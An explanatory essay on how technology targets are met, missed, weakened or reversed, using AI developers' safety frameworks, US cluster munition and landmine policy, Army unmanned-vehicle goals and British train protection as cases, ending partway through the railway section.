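# Missed, dropped and reversed technology targets, and the durability of AI developers' commitments

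## What a technology target is and how targets end

A technology target is a result, with a measure or a deadline, that an organisation or a legislature says somebody will reach. Governments set targets for car exhaust and railway safety equipment, armed services for replacing weapons, and companies for their own products. Since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published a newer kind of target, promising to test their most capable models for severe dangers and to take certain steps if the tests find any.

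Organisations fail to meet many of their targets as announced. They deliver late, lower the figure, withdraw the promise or stop mentioning it. How often that happens, and why, affects how much a regulator, a customer or a rival can rely on an AI developer's published promise.

### The parts of a target

In an invented example, the bus company of a mid-sized city announces in 2020 that all 400 of its buses will run on batteries by the end of 2025, provided that the national government keeps paying half the price of each new bus. The company's board set the target. The measure is the number of battery buses out of 400, the deadline is 31 December 2025, and the condition is continued government funding. The fifth part of a target, which announcements tend to leave out, is who can change it. Here the board can, by a vote at any of its meetings.

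Small differences in wording matter. "All 400 buses" may or may not include the ones that subcontractors drive. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers rewrite their published promises, lists six dimensions on which a commitment's binding effect can change: its scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor who must perform it, the strength of the obligation (from "must" down to "may"), what the promiser will disclose, and the consequence that follows. A revision that alters at least one of the six is a material change. The list applies nearly as well to bus targets. If "will run on batteries" becomes "should run on batteries", the target is weaker even though the number and the date are the same.

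Targets also differ in who sets them. A mandate is a target imposed by law or by order of a higher authority. A voluntary commitment is a target or rule that an organisation publishes for itself without a legal duty to do so. The organisation usually also measures its own progress, and it can release itself from the commitment. Had the city council written the bus target into a by-law, the company would have needed the council's agreement to move the date. Companies do sometimes get such agreement, so mandates can be changed too. Some mandates are technology-forcing rules, which demand performance that existing technology cannot yet deliver at acceptable cost and so rely on engineers to improve it.

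The bus target is a performance target, meaning that somebody has to deliver something, and in 2023 anyone can check progress by counting the buses. Suppose the company also promises to take any model of battery bus that fails a fire test off the road until the manufacturer has fixed the fault. This is a promise to refrain. It has no deadline, and the company has to do little to keep it until a bus fails the test. The company must then withdraw every bus of that model at once, quite possibly in a week when it is short of buses. After five years without a failed test, an outsider would still know very little about whether the company would keep the promise. The counterpart in AI is the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready.

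### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Pause commitments usually appear in a safety framework, an AI developer's published document on how it will test for and handle severe risks from its models. Companies give these documents different titles, such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework or Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the developer Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have since joined.

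A typical framework starts from a few dangers, most often help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each danger, the company describes a capability threshold, meaning a level of skill at which a model would pose a severe risk, and says how and when it will test models for that level. The framework also sets out safeguards for models that cross the threshold. Some keep users from getting dangerous help. Others protect the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its refusals.

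Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. All twelve contain safeguards for deployment. Nine contain conditions for halting a release and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve, on the other hand, contain provisions for their own revision. (The count predates a rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026.)

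Most frameworks rely mainly on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The tripwire is a model that can coach a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, to a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Until the developer can meet both conditions, it should not release or even keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when the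 warning signs appear.

Developers cannot directly test whether a model has reached the tripwire, because the decisive experiment would have novices build and release a real weapon. Most instead set the model an easier task, such as answering questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on the easier task is very unlikely to manage the harder one, but doing well is much weaker evidence of danger, since a model may know the material and still be poor at coaching a novice. Developers can allow for this with a buffer, acting when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. So the "then" part has at least sometimes led to action,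 though on the developers' own account of the tests.

Many of these promises have an escape clause, which lets the promiser lower its standard under stated conditions. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends one for early voluntary commitments, under which a developer might stop adhering if a rival that has made no such promise comes close to building a more capable model. Without the clause, careful developers could fall behind careless ones. But it also lets developers abandon a pause commitment because of competition, which is the most likely reason they would break one anyway. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run.

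Frameworks are also becoming less voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) notes that large developers in California can now be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

### Seven endings

The bus company's target can end in at least seven ways.

| Ending | What happens to the 400 buses |
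|---|---|
| Met | All 400 run on batteries on 31 December 2025. |
| Met late | On that date 310 do. The company keeps buying and retires its last diesel bus in March 2027. |
| Missed | On that date 310 do. The company admits the shortfall and never closes it. |
| Extended | In 2024 the board moves the deadline to 2028. |
| Weakened | In 2024 the board keeps the date but starts to count hybrids as battery buses. |
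| Quietly dropped | From 2023 the annual report no longer gives the number of battery buses, and the company orders new diesels. Nobody announces anything. |
| Openly reversed | In 2023 the board withdraws the target in public and gives its reasons. |

One target can pass through several of these. If the board extends the deadline to 2028 and the last diesel goes in 2027, the company has met the new target early and the old one late. Researchers will therefore find more success if they score organisations against the latest version of their targets rather than the first. The first version is the better measure of reliability, because other people based their plans on it. If the national government stops paying in 2022 and the company stops buying, the company has still kept its word, because its target was conditional on that funding, even though the city still has its diesels.

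Promises not to do something fit the table less well. If a company promises not to run buses that fail a fire test, the promise is untested until a bus fails. The company then either takes the bus off the road or breaks the promise. Even if no bus ever fails, the company can weaken the promise by making the test easier, or quietly drop it by no longer running the test.

The twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments were to have their frameworks ready by the AI summit in France in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve have published frameworks, and Zhu still counts twelve in 2026. Six or eight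 signatories have therefore missed the target, depending on whether the IBM and Samsung documents qualify. The count is uncertain even though the target has a fixed date and a very simple measure. Until one of the six publishes a framework, an outsider cannot tell from the index whether it is late or has quietly given up.

An open reversal is easier to recognise but harder to judge. Suppose the bus company finds in 2023 that its batteries run flat on the hill routes and that overhead wires would do the job for less money. The target was then a mistake, and it would be obstinate to keep pursuing it. Or suppose the board abandons the target for lack of money, but the company already has 240 battery buses, a depot full of chargers and mechanics who can repair the buses. The company has failed to reach the 400 it promised, but it may have achieved considerably more than it would have with no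 target. Nobody can observe that alternative, and perhaps the company would have bought 200 anyway.

Both considerations apply to AI. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in use "could look ill-conceived after just another year or two". The Carnegie Endowment paper also quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other teams had to step up hiring to prepare for the company's next safety level. This is Anthropic's own account, but such staff and security systems can outlast the promise that prompted them.

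Outsiders can't easily tell whether a promiser has learned something or is backing out, and the promiser has every reason to describe backing out as learning. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened frameworks without clear justification. They contrast these with the third version of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally but came with extensive published reasoning. Publishing reasons helps because other people can dispute them, though the reasons may still be bad. It also helps to check whether the promiser has learned something new since making the promise or is citing a problem that anyone could have foreseen, as the bus company could have foreseen the problem with hills in 2020.

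### What each kind of evidence can show

The most natural way to find out why targets fail is to study some that did. A historian with access to minutes and letters can establish who knew what and the order in which things went wrong, and no other method gets as close to causes. But these cases come to attention because the targets failed, and a researcher who studies only failures can't tell whether successful targets faced the same problems. Suppose suppliers delivered late in eight of ten cities that abandoned their battery-bus targets. If suppliers were also late in eight of ten cities that met their targets, late delivery would not explain why the others failed.

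This is the problem of selecting cases by outcome, and adding more failures does not solve it. Ten more abandoned targets would only make the eight out of ten look more reliable. It helps to compare these cases with organisations that faced the same pressure and kept their targets. A single case can show that a path to failure is possible, but not that it is common. The records are also uneven. A spectacular failure leaves inquiries and court files, while a met target leaves a press release and a quietly dropped one may leave nothing.

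Large samples deal with the first of these problems. A researcher who lists every target of a certain type, whatever became of it, can calculate how often organisations meet such targets. But the list will contain little detail about each one. It may show that a board moved a date, but seldom why. Patterns across the targets are suggestive at best. If targets with distant deadlines fail more often, the distance may be to blame, or organisations may give distant deadlines to their hardest jobs.

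An experimenter can test whether publicity makes people keep their promises by randomly assigning some participants to promise in public and others in private. If the public group keeps its promises more often, by a margin too large to be chance, publicity is the cause. But people who play for small sums for an hour have no shareholders, and no competitor about to release a better product. This kind of experiment is therefore better evidence that publicity has an effect than of how strong the effect would be in a company.

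Much of the evidence about AI developers comes from documents. Zhu traces each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and records whether the developer retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added it. Relocation is a separate category because a promise that disappears from the framework may survive in a companion document. This comparison can expose a silent revision, a material change that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. Stelling and colleagues instead scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, giving lower marks for language such as "may consider".

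Neither method shows what companies actually do. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company may manage risks more carefully than its published document suggests, or may publish promises and not follow through. Sociologists of organisations use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between stated rules and actual practice. Independent auditors could tell the two kinds of company apart, but Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance with the frameworks. They also list how far companies keep their voluntary commitments among the gaps in the evidence.

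The evidence is limited, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on the security of model weights, which is half of the "then" in Karnofsky's example. The low security score may partly reflect secrecy, since outsiders can look for a watermark but a good security team does not publicize its work.

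## Military case histories: cluster munitions, landmines and unmanned vehicles

In June 2008 the United States Department of Defense ordered the armed services to develop safer, far more reliable cluster munitions and to stop using the old ones at the end of 2018, even if the replacements weren't ready. That duty to stop makes the policy more like an AI developer's pause commitment than most government targets are. The Department withdrew the deadline thirteen months before it fell due.

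### The 2008 policy

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters from a few dozen to several hundred smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Commanders value cluster munitions against spread-out or moving targets, such as a column of troops, because one can replace many other weapons. But some submunitions fail to explode and remain dangerous for years to anyone who disturbs them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), some manufacturers claim dud rates, the share of submunitions that fail to explode, of 2 to 5 percent, while mine clearance specialists have often reported 10 to 30 percent. In Laos, which US forces bombed heavily in the 1960s and 1970s, the Red Cross estimates that 9 to 27 million unexploded submunitions remained after the war. They have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties.

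On 30 May 2008 a group of countries agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most of these weapons. The United States did not join, and three weeks later Robert Gates, the defense secretary, signed his department's own policy. The State Department's *Guidance on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a cable to US embassies, sets out the rule. By the end of 2018 the Defense Department would stop using cluster munitions that leave more than 1 percent of their armed submunitions unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". Until then, the senior commander of a region could approve the use of less reliable ones. After that nobody could approve their use, and the Congressional Research Service describes the requirement as "unwaiverable".

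Gates extended a standard set in 2001 by one of his predecessors, William Cohen, who ordered that submunitions entering full production from fiscal year 2005 must fail less than 1 percent of the time. Cohen's rule covered only new purchases and allowed waivers, but Gates applied the same figure to weapons already in storage. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* reproduces a 2004 Pentagon list of 5.5 million cluster munitions containing about 728 million submunitions. The Department thought only one type, an air-dropped anti-vehicle bomb called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, met the standard. The list includes about 3,100 of them, so the policy required the military to give up more than 99.9 percent of its stock.

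The State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008), which gave diplomats answers for allied governments, explains that the policy allowed ten years because replacements would take a long time to develop and buy. It adds that the weapons provide capabilities that "cannot be relinquished until suitable replacements are available". If that was true, the military could keep its promise to stop at the end of 2018 only if the replacements arrived in time. Officials had in effect attached a condition to the target within a month of signing it, but they put it in guidance for diplomats and left the deadline itself unconditional.

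Campaigners criticized the policy from the start. In *U.S. Out of Step with Allies with Hollow "New" Cluster Bomb Policy* (2008), the Cluster Munition Coalition objected that the United States would keep using its stockpile for another decade and that a limit on claimed failure rates would not protect civilians.

### What a 1 percent dud rate involves

The M26 artillery rocket, one of the most common weapons on the 2004 list, holds 644 submunitions. Its launcher carries 12 rockets, so a full salvo scatters 7,728 submunitions. A dud rate of 1 percent would leave about 77 of them unexploded, and a rate of 16 percent would leave about 1,240. Human Rights Watch reports that testers have found rates of 14 to 23 percent for the types of submunition used in these rockets and in US artillery shells, which would leave roughly 1,080 to 1,780 duds per salvo. Meeting the 1 percent standard would therefore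 have removed well over nine-tenths of the hazard from each salvo, although 77 unexploded submunitions is still a large number.

A 1 percent dud rate is also hard to prove. To show with 95 percent confidence that a submunition's dud rate is no higher than 1 percent, testers need at least 299 tests in a row without a failure. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of such a run would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or 4.95 percent, just below the 5 percent threshold. A test plan that tolerates one dud needs 473 tests.

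A single rocket holds 644 submunitions, but they are not really independent trials, because they come from the same batch, fly through the same air and land on the same ground. The policy also covered every environment in which the military meant to use the weapon. Soft mud and tree branches both cause duds, so a perfect score on a dry test range is little evidence of reliability in either condition. If testers want 95 percent confidence for each of five kinds of terrain, they need 1,495 successes.

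A weapon that meets the standard can also fail the test. One with a true dud rate of 0.5 percent, half the maximum the policy allowed, has only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 tests without a dud. To pass about three times in four, it would need a rate of 0.1 percent. Larger tests ease this problem but cost more. Under the State Department's guidance, each service would verify the dud rate of its own munitions, including after use in combat.

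### Ten years of development

The Army stopped buying one non-compliant weapon almost at once, in December 2008. This was a guided rocket warhead whose submunitions had dud rates of up to 5 percent. To replace its old M26 rockets, the Army chose a warhead that has no submunitions and bursts into fragments. By 2016 it was spending $1.3 billion on these warheads, according to Human Rights Watch.

The new warhead couldn't do everything the old one did, as Joseph Trevithick explains in The War Zone's *Here's What You Need to Know*. Its fragments work against troops and unarmoured trucks but do little to tanks, and each rocket covers a much smaller area, so artillery units would need more time and more rockets for the same job. "Smart" submunitions, which carry sensors and steer their charge at a vehicle, can destroy tanks, but a 155mm shell holds only two of them, against 88 grenades in a common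 older shell. They are also expensive. In April 2018 the Army ordered 1,250 of the Swedish BONUS shells for $71 million, or about $57,000 per shell.

The obvious alternative was to build a cheap grenade that almost never fails, but progress was slow. The Navy was working on a shell that arms all its grenades with a single electric current, and the Army on one with several fuzes and a self-destruct timer. Both were still in research and development at the end of 2017. The Pentagon estimated that the Army's artillery stockpile held more than 80 percent of US cluster munitions. Yet Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* dates the start of programmes to develop replacements for artillery submunitions to 2018, the year of the deadline. The Department had paid for earlier research but had left very little time to turn it into a usable weapon.

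Meanwhile, in August 2016, Textron stopped making the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the one weapon that supposedly met the standard. It cited fewer orders and the political difficulty of getting sales approved. Textron was the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions. Saudi forces had been dropping the bomb in Yemen, where Human Rights Watch found unexploded submunitions after at least three attacks, casting doubt on whether the weapon's dud rate stayed below 1 percent in use.

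The policy did reduce the stockpile. The Department told Congress in August 2017 that it had destroyed 3.7 million cluster munitions, containing about 407 million submunitions, since 2008. Roughly as many more had been taken out of active service and were awaiting disposal. (Together the two batches exceed the total listed in 2004, so that list must have been incomplete.) By comparison, the 29 treaty members that had finished destroying their stocks had destroyed 175 million submunitions in total. Some of the American weapons were old, and the Army might well have scrapped them without any policy. Even so, recording the target only as "missed" would leave out a large reduction in the stockpile.

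### The 2017 reversal

On 30 November 2017 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defense secretary, replaced the Gates policy. The military would keep its existing cluster munitions until it had better weapons in "sufficient quantities", a phrase he did not define, and commanders could approve their use in the meantime. The new policy set no deadline. The 1 percent standard now applied only to purchases, and the Department could instead buy submunitions that disarm themselves electronically or weapons that the treaty does not prohibit. In an emergency, commanders could accept older cluster munitions from elsewhere.

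Tom Crosson, a Pentagon spokesman, gave two main reasons for putting off the ban. According to CBS News' *Pentagon puts off planned ban on use of cluster bombs*, he told reporters that despite its efforts the military had been unable to produce bombs with failure rates of 1 percent or less, and that nobody could say how long it would take. He told CNN (2017) that giving up the current stock would have created "a critical capability gap" and risked greater military and civilian casualties in a war. Shanahan added that potential adversaries had built up their forces since 2008 and that the United States must not lose its competitive advantage over them. He and the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific pointed to a possible war with North Korea. Shanahan also argued that cluster munitions may do less unintended damage than the ordinary shells and bombs that would replace them.

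These were serious reasons, but the Department had known since 2008 that a capability gap would open if the replacements were late. When it announced the Gates policy that year, its spokeswoman Almarah Belk used the same argument against the treaty. She said in the Department of Defense's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) that the military had no alternative to cluster munitions, so giving them all up would leave a critical gap in its capabilities. Over the next nine years, the Department learned that the replacements would be late. Shanahan's memo partly explains why, referring to several years of budgets that "under-invested in replacement systems".

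Human Rights Watch answered that the United States, having failed to make "safe" cluster munitions, had decided to keep using "unsafe" ones. It also pointed out that US forces had used the weapons only once since the invasion of Iraq in 2003, in a strike in Yemen in 2009. This weakens the claim that they are indispensable but doesn't refute it, because the Pentagon was worried about a large ground war and had not fought one since 2003. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, defended the new policy as a stop-gap that bought time for better weapons and avoided a "self-imposed capability gap". His defence would be more convincing if the stop-gap had an end date. The Congressional Research Service asked whether the Pentagon and its suppliers would still invest in replacements once nobody urgently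 needed them.

Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning against the decision, reported that after the announcement senior Pentagon officials described the old deadline as "an aspirational goal". It is the only public source for the phrase. If the officials did say this, they misrepresented the original policy. An aspirational goal is one that people accept they may not reach, but Gates had signed a rule that allowed commanders no exemptions. Crosson said publicly that the Department remained committed to the same end-state as in 2008. It did still aim for safer weapons, but it had dropped its promise to stop using unsafe ones.

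The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2022) confirms that there was still no deadline four years later. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* records that in July 2023 President Biden's administration announced it would send artillery-fired cluster munitions from US stocks to Ukraine. Since fiscal year 2008 Congress had applied the same 1 percent limit to exports through its budget laws, and that limit remained in force after the Gates policy ended. The Pentagon put the dud rate of the shells for Ukraine at no more than 2.35 percent, which was far below the rates that Human Rights Watch cites for such submunitions but still more than twice the limit, so Biden used a presidential waiver to send them.

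### One-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015

In Section 220 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, passed in 2000, Congress set the armed forces two targets for unmanned vehicles. A third of the aircraft meant for strikes deep inside enemy territory were to fly without a pilot on board by 2010, a target that *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007) quotes. A third of operational ground combat vehicles were to be unmanned by 2015. Later accounts have sometimes misstated the scope of the ground target. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, describes it as 30 percent of all Army vehicles, which would include supply trucks and so cover a much bigger fleet and easier driving.

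The Army already had a programme that might have delivered such vehicles. General Eric Shinseki had introduced Future Combat Systems in 1999 as a family of manned and unmanned vehicles and aircraft connected by a network. Sensors were meant to show soldiers the whole battlefield so that they could destroy an enemy before he came into view, which would allow vehicles to have much lighter armour. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV) Program* (2019) attributes the programme's failure to several critical technologies that did not work as the Army had imagined, leaders who kept changing the requirements, and an industry-led management arrangement that proved too complicated. Costs rose by 25 percent, which is not unusual for a large project. In 2009 Defense Secretary Gates, who had also signed the cluster munitions policy, effectively cancelled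 the programme. The Army had spent $21.4 billion and had not yet reached production.

Nothing on that scale replaced it in time. As the deadline approached, Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, acknowledged that the service would fall well short of the target. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* reports that she called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. She also said that unmanned ground vehicles had turned out to be useful for certain missions, such as dealing with roadside bombs. Robots can do that job slowly and keep soldiers away from explosions, but they contributed very little to the target because it counted combat vehicles.

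Driving across a battlefield remained hard to automate. In 2019 the Army planned three sizes of robotic combat vehicle to scout ahead of manned vehicles and guard their flanks. Operators in the manned vehicles would steer the robots by remote control, and the Army hoped that better navigation and AI would later let one person control several. In 2020, five years after the deadline, Chris Lowrance of the Army's AI Task Force told FedScoop that the problem of handling unfamiliar city streets was "not solved". Shawn McKay, who led a RAND study of automated Army vehicles, said that human operators still had to watch the road and take over when the system could not cope.

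The vehicle that these robots were to accompany shows what can happen when a buyer does hold to an ambitious date. The Army first planned to equip a unit with it by 2032, then moved the date up to 2026. Companies complained that they could not meet about 100 mandatory requirements in 15 months, and BAE Systems dropped out. A team of Raytheon and Rheinmetall could not get its prototype from Germany to the test site by the 1 October 2019 deadline for bids, and the Army reportedly refused a four-week extension. That left one bidder in a competition that was supposed to give the Army a good vehicle.

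### Landmine policy since 1997

Anti-personnel landmines pose the same danger to civilians as unexploded submunitions, and US presidents have changed the rules on them repeatedly.

| Year | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | Clinton | Stop using them outside Korea by 2003, and join the treaty banning them by 2006 if the military has found alternatives |
| 2004 | Bush | Do not join the treaty; stop using mines that never switch themselves off after 2010; allow self-destructing mines anywhere |
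| 2014 | Obama | Stop producing and buying them, and use them only in Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Allow self-destructing mines anywhere, with a commander's approval |
| 2022 | Biden | Use them only in Korea |
| 2025 | Trump | Allow self-destructing mines anywhere, with a commander's approval |

The latest change came on 2 December 2025, in a memo from the secretary of the Department of War (2025), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. President Trump had rescinded Biden's policy, and the memo immediately replaced it with interim rules. The secretary also ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days. He said he expected the results to include no geographic limits on the use of mines and an end to destroying mines that still work.

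Every president since Clinton has replaced his predecessor's policy. Biden also departed from his own in November 2024, when he agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. When a president promised to use mines only in Korea, foreign governments and mine clearance charities could rely on that promise for about as long as he stayed in office.

Bush's 2004 promise to give up persistent mines, which stay live indefinitely, has lasted much longer. None of the three presidents since has withdrawn it, and the interim policy of 2025 explicitly continues it. That policy requires every mine to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a back-up that disarms it if that fails. The promise hardly restricts the military, because mines with self-destruct mechanisms already exist and do the same job, whereas the rules that keep changing would stop commanders from doing something they want to do. An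 international agreement that the United States has accepted also requires such mechanisms on mines that aircraft or artillery scatter.

### Technology, cost, threat and successors

Immature technology best explains why the target for unmanned vehicles was missed. Twenty years after Congress set it, the vehicles' developers still called the central problem unsolved, and more money in 2005 would probably not have solved it. Immature technology explains less about cluster munitions. By the Pentagon's own account, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon had a very low dud rate, but it was expensive. India's 2008 order for 510 of them, at an estimated $375 million, works out at about $735,000 a bomb. Engineers could also make a cheap weapon that covered a wide area, but they could not make one with a very low dud rate, so technology and cost were largely the same obstacle. The Department also admitted that it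 had spent too little on replacements. An earlier start would have tested whether the target was possible, though nobody can say whether it would have produced a reliable grenade by 2018.

The threat worsened between 2008 and 2017, as Russia seized Crimea and North Korea tested missiles of much longer range. But a worsening threat doesn't lead every government to the same decision. Germany, which is far closer to Russia than the United States is, had finished destroying 573,000 cluster munitions by November 2015. It had signed the treaty, whose test was easier to meet than the American one. The treaty exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is heavy, seeks out a single target and can destroy itself, and it sets no maximum dud rate for them. Germany could therefore keep its own smart shell because of its design, without proving a failure rate in mud and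 snow. Countries can also leave the treaty, as Lithuania did in March 2025 because of Russia.

The threat explanation fits landmine policy even less well. The 2025 memo cites one of the most dangerous security environments in American history. Yet Biden tightened the rules in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the danger of a large ground war was plainly rising. The timing of the policy changes matches changes of president much more closely than changes in the threat.

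The cluster munitions policy survived a change of government, and Obama's administration confirmed in 2011 that it would continue to implement it. Keeping the policy required little of the United States at that point. It had been useful immediately, because officials presented it as an alternative to a complete ban and meant to use it in the arms talks that began in July 2008. The United States would not have to give up the old weapons, with nothing equivalent to replace them, until ten years after the policy was announced, and that task would fall to people who had not made the promise. Economists use the term "time inconsistency" for a plan that is best when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Because the policy was set out only in a defense secretary's memo, his successors could end it with another memo.

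In April 2017, seven months before the Pentagon changed course, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy introduced a bill to write the 1 percent limit on use into law. The bill went to committee but did not pass. If it had, Shanahan would have needed a vote of Congress to drop the limit. The Ukraine transfers suggest that even a law might not have kept the limit in place in wartime, if it had included a waiver like the one for exports.

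Destroyed weapons are harder to restore than a policy. Shanahan's memo did not bring back the 407 million submunitions that the Department had destroyed after 2008, and replacing them would mean buying new ones. The same applies to mines, which may be why the 2025 memo allows the services to destroy only those that are inoperable or unsafe.

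## Railway case histories: automatic train protection

Britain and the United States both promised to fit their railways with equipment that stops a train when the driver misses a red signal. British Rail, the state-owned railway, accepted the target in 1989, and British engineers had a working system by 1994. The government dropped the target in 1995 because the system would cost too much for each death it prevented. American railways finished installing their equipment in December 2020, five years late.

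### How the equipment stops a train

A train travelling at 200 km/h and slowing by 0.75 metres per second every second needs about two kilometres to stop. Drivers therefore have to start braking at a caution signal, well before they can see the red one. The older British equipment sounded a horn in the cab at a caution or red signal and braked the train if the driver did not press a button in response. If the driver pressed the button out of habit and carried on, the equipment did not brake the train.

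Automatic train protection (ATP) works even if the driver doesn't respond. Transmitters beside the track send information about upcoming signals and speed limits to a computer on the train. The computer continuously calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. For the train described above, that speed is just under 100 km/h when the red signal is 500 metres away. ATP relies on the signals being correct, so it won't stop a train at a signal that wrongly shows green.

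### Britain's promise

The crash that led to the British target was of this last kind. On 12 December 1988, near Clapham Junction in London, a wiring fault kept a signal from turning red while a train stood on the line beyond it. The next train ran into the back of the first and 35 people died. ATP would not have saved them. Anthony Hidden, who led the public inquiry, still included it among his 93 recommendations. British Rail accepted his report in full, according to The Herald, and was already developing the system. In Parliament, the transport secretary, Cecil Parkinson, described British Rail as "already committed" to ATP (Hansard, 1989).

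White (1999), in *Clapham rail crash killed 35*, quotes Hidden's recommendation that British Rail fit ATP fully within five years, with priority for busy lines. The five years would start only after "the specific type of ATP system has been selected", and Hidden set no date for the selection. British Rail then tried two systems, on the Chiltern and Great Western lines, and arguably the five years had not begun when the government dropped the plan. White also quotes Parkinson promising that a shortage of money would not hamper British Rail in any way.

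In 1993 the government decided to privatise the railway, and British Rail postponed installing automatic train protection. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) quotes British Rail's board telling the chief railway inspector that a "tight financial situation" and uncertainty about the future had affected the installation timetable.

The government was open about the reversal. Hansard (1995) records that on 30 March 1995 Brian Mawhinney, by then transport secretary, announced that ATP would not be installed across the whole network because "the costs far outweigh the benefits". He had put British Rail's report in the Commons library the previous summer, and the independent Health and Safety Commission endorsed its conclusion. He said the accidents that ATP would prevent accounted for about 3 percent of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and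 suicides. The pilots would continue, new high-speed lines would have ATP as standard, and engineers would work on cheaper devices for the rest of the network.

### The cost of each death averted

*The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) sets out the calculation, using official documents. ATP would cost £482 million over 20 years, in present value discounted at 8 percent a year. British Rail put the net cost at about £759 million in undiscounted cash, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1996). Preventing deaths and injuries was valued at £25 million, and preventing damage and disruption at £32 million. The total benefit was therefore £57 million, or 12 pence for every pound spent.

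The £25 million is based on an official value of £784,000 for preventing one death. Economists derive such values from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Dividing £25 million by £784,000 gives about 32 deaths averted, with injuries counted as fractions of a death and later deaths discounted as money is. Subtracting the £32 million of avoided damage from the cost leaves £450 million, or roughly £14 million for each death averted, which was 18 times the official value.

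The same £14 million appears in Maidment's *'The Toss of a Coin', Chapter 13 / 1*, a memoir of safety work at British Rail after Clapham. Maidment had ranked the possible safety schemes by their cost per life saved. The vast majority cost either below about £2 million or above £10 million, and only about five fell in between. The cheaper schemes included better training and clearing debris from the lineside. ATP would therefore have been too expensive under any limit British Rail set between £2 million and £10 million.

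British law did not require ATP at that price. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and since a 1949 case the courts have let them refuse a precaution only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Evans points out that this favours safety more than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would. Even so, the safety regulator thought the cost of network-wide ATP was grossly disproportionate.

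### The substitute and the two crashes

One of the cheaper devices became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It checks a train's speed only at certain points on the approach to a signal and applies the brakes if the train is going too fast. Railtrack, the company that took over the tracks, estimated that TPWS would prevent about 65 percent of accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about 20 percent of the cost of ATP.

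It came too late for two crashes west of London. At Southall in September 1997, an express on the Great Western line, one of the two pilot routes, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express carried ATP equipment that was not in use, although Mawhinney had told Parliament that the pilots would "continue in service". According to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*, the crash gave the incentive to bring the Great Western pilot into full operation. The 1995 decision is hardly to blame for Southall, since it left that line's ATP in place.

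The Ladbroke Grove crash of October 1999 is a stronger case against the decision. A Thames Trains local train passed a red signal and collided head-on with an express, killing 31 people. Thames Trains had not fitted ATP to its trains, and consultants had advised it in 1998 that doing so was not worth the cost.

By then TPWS was compulsory. Regulations made in the summer of 1999 required railways to fit ATP where reasonably practicable and TPWS everywhere else by the end of 2003 (Hansard, 2002). The railways met that deadline. Evans estimates that TPWS cost £550 million and brought safety benefits of £99 million, or 18 pence for every pound spent, hardly better than the 12 pence on which ATP had been rejected. Parliament required TPWS outright, which avoided the question of whether it was reasonably practicable. Maidment, in *'The Toss of a Coin', Chapter 13 / 2*, attributes the decision to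 fund it partly to British Rail's research on human error.

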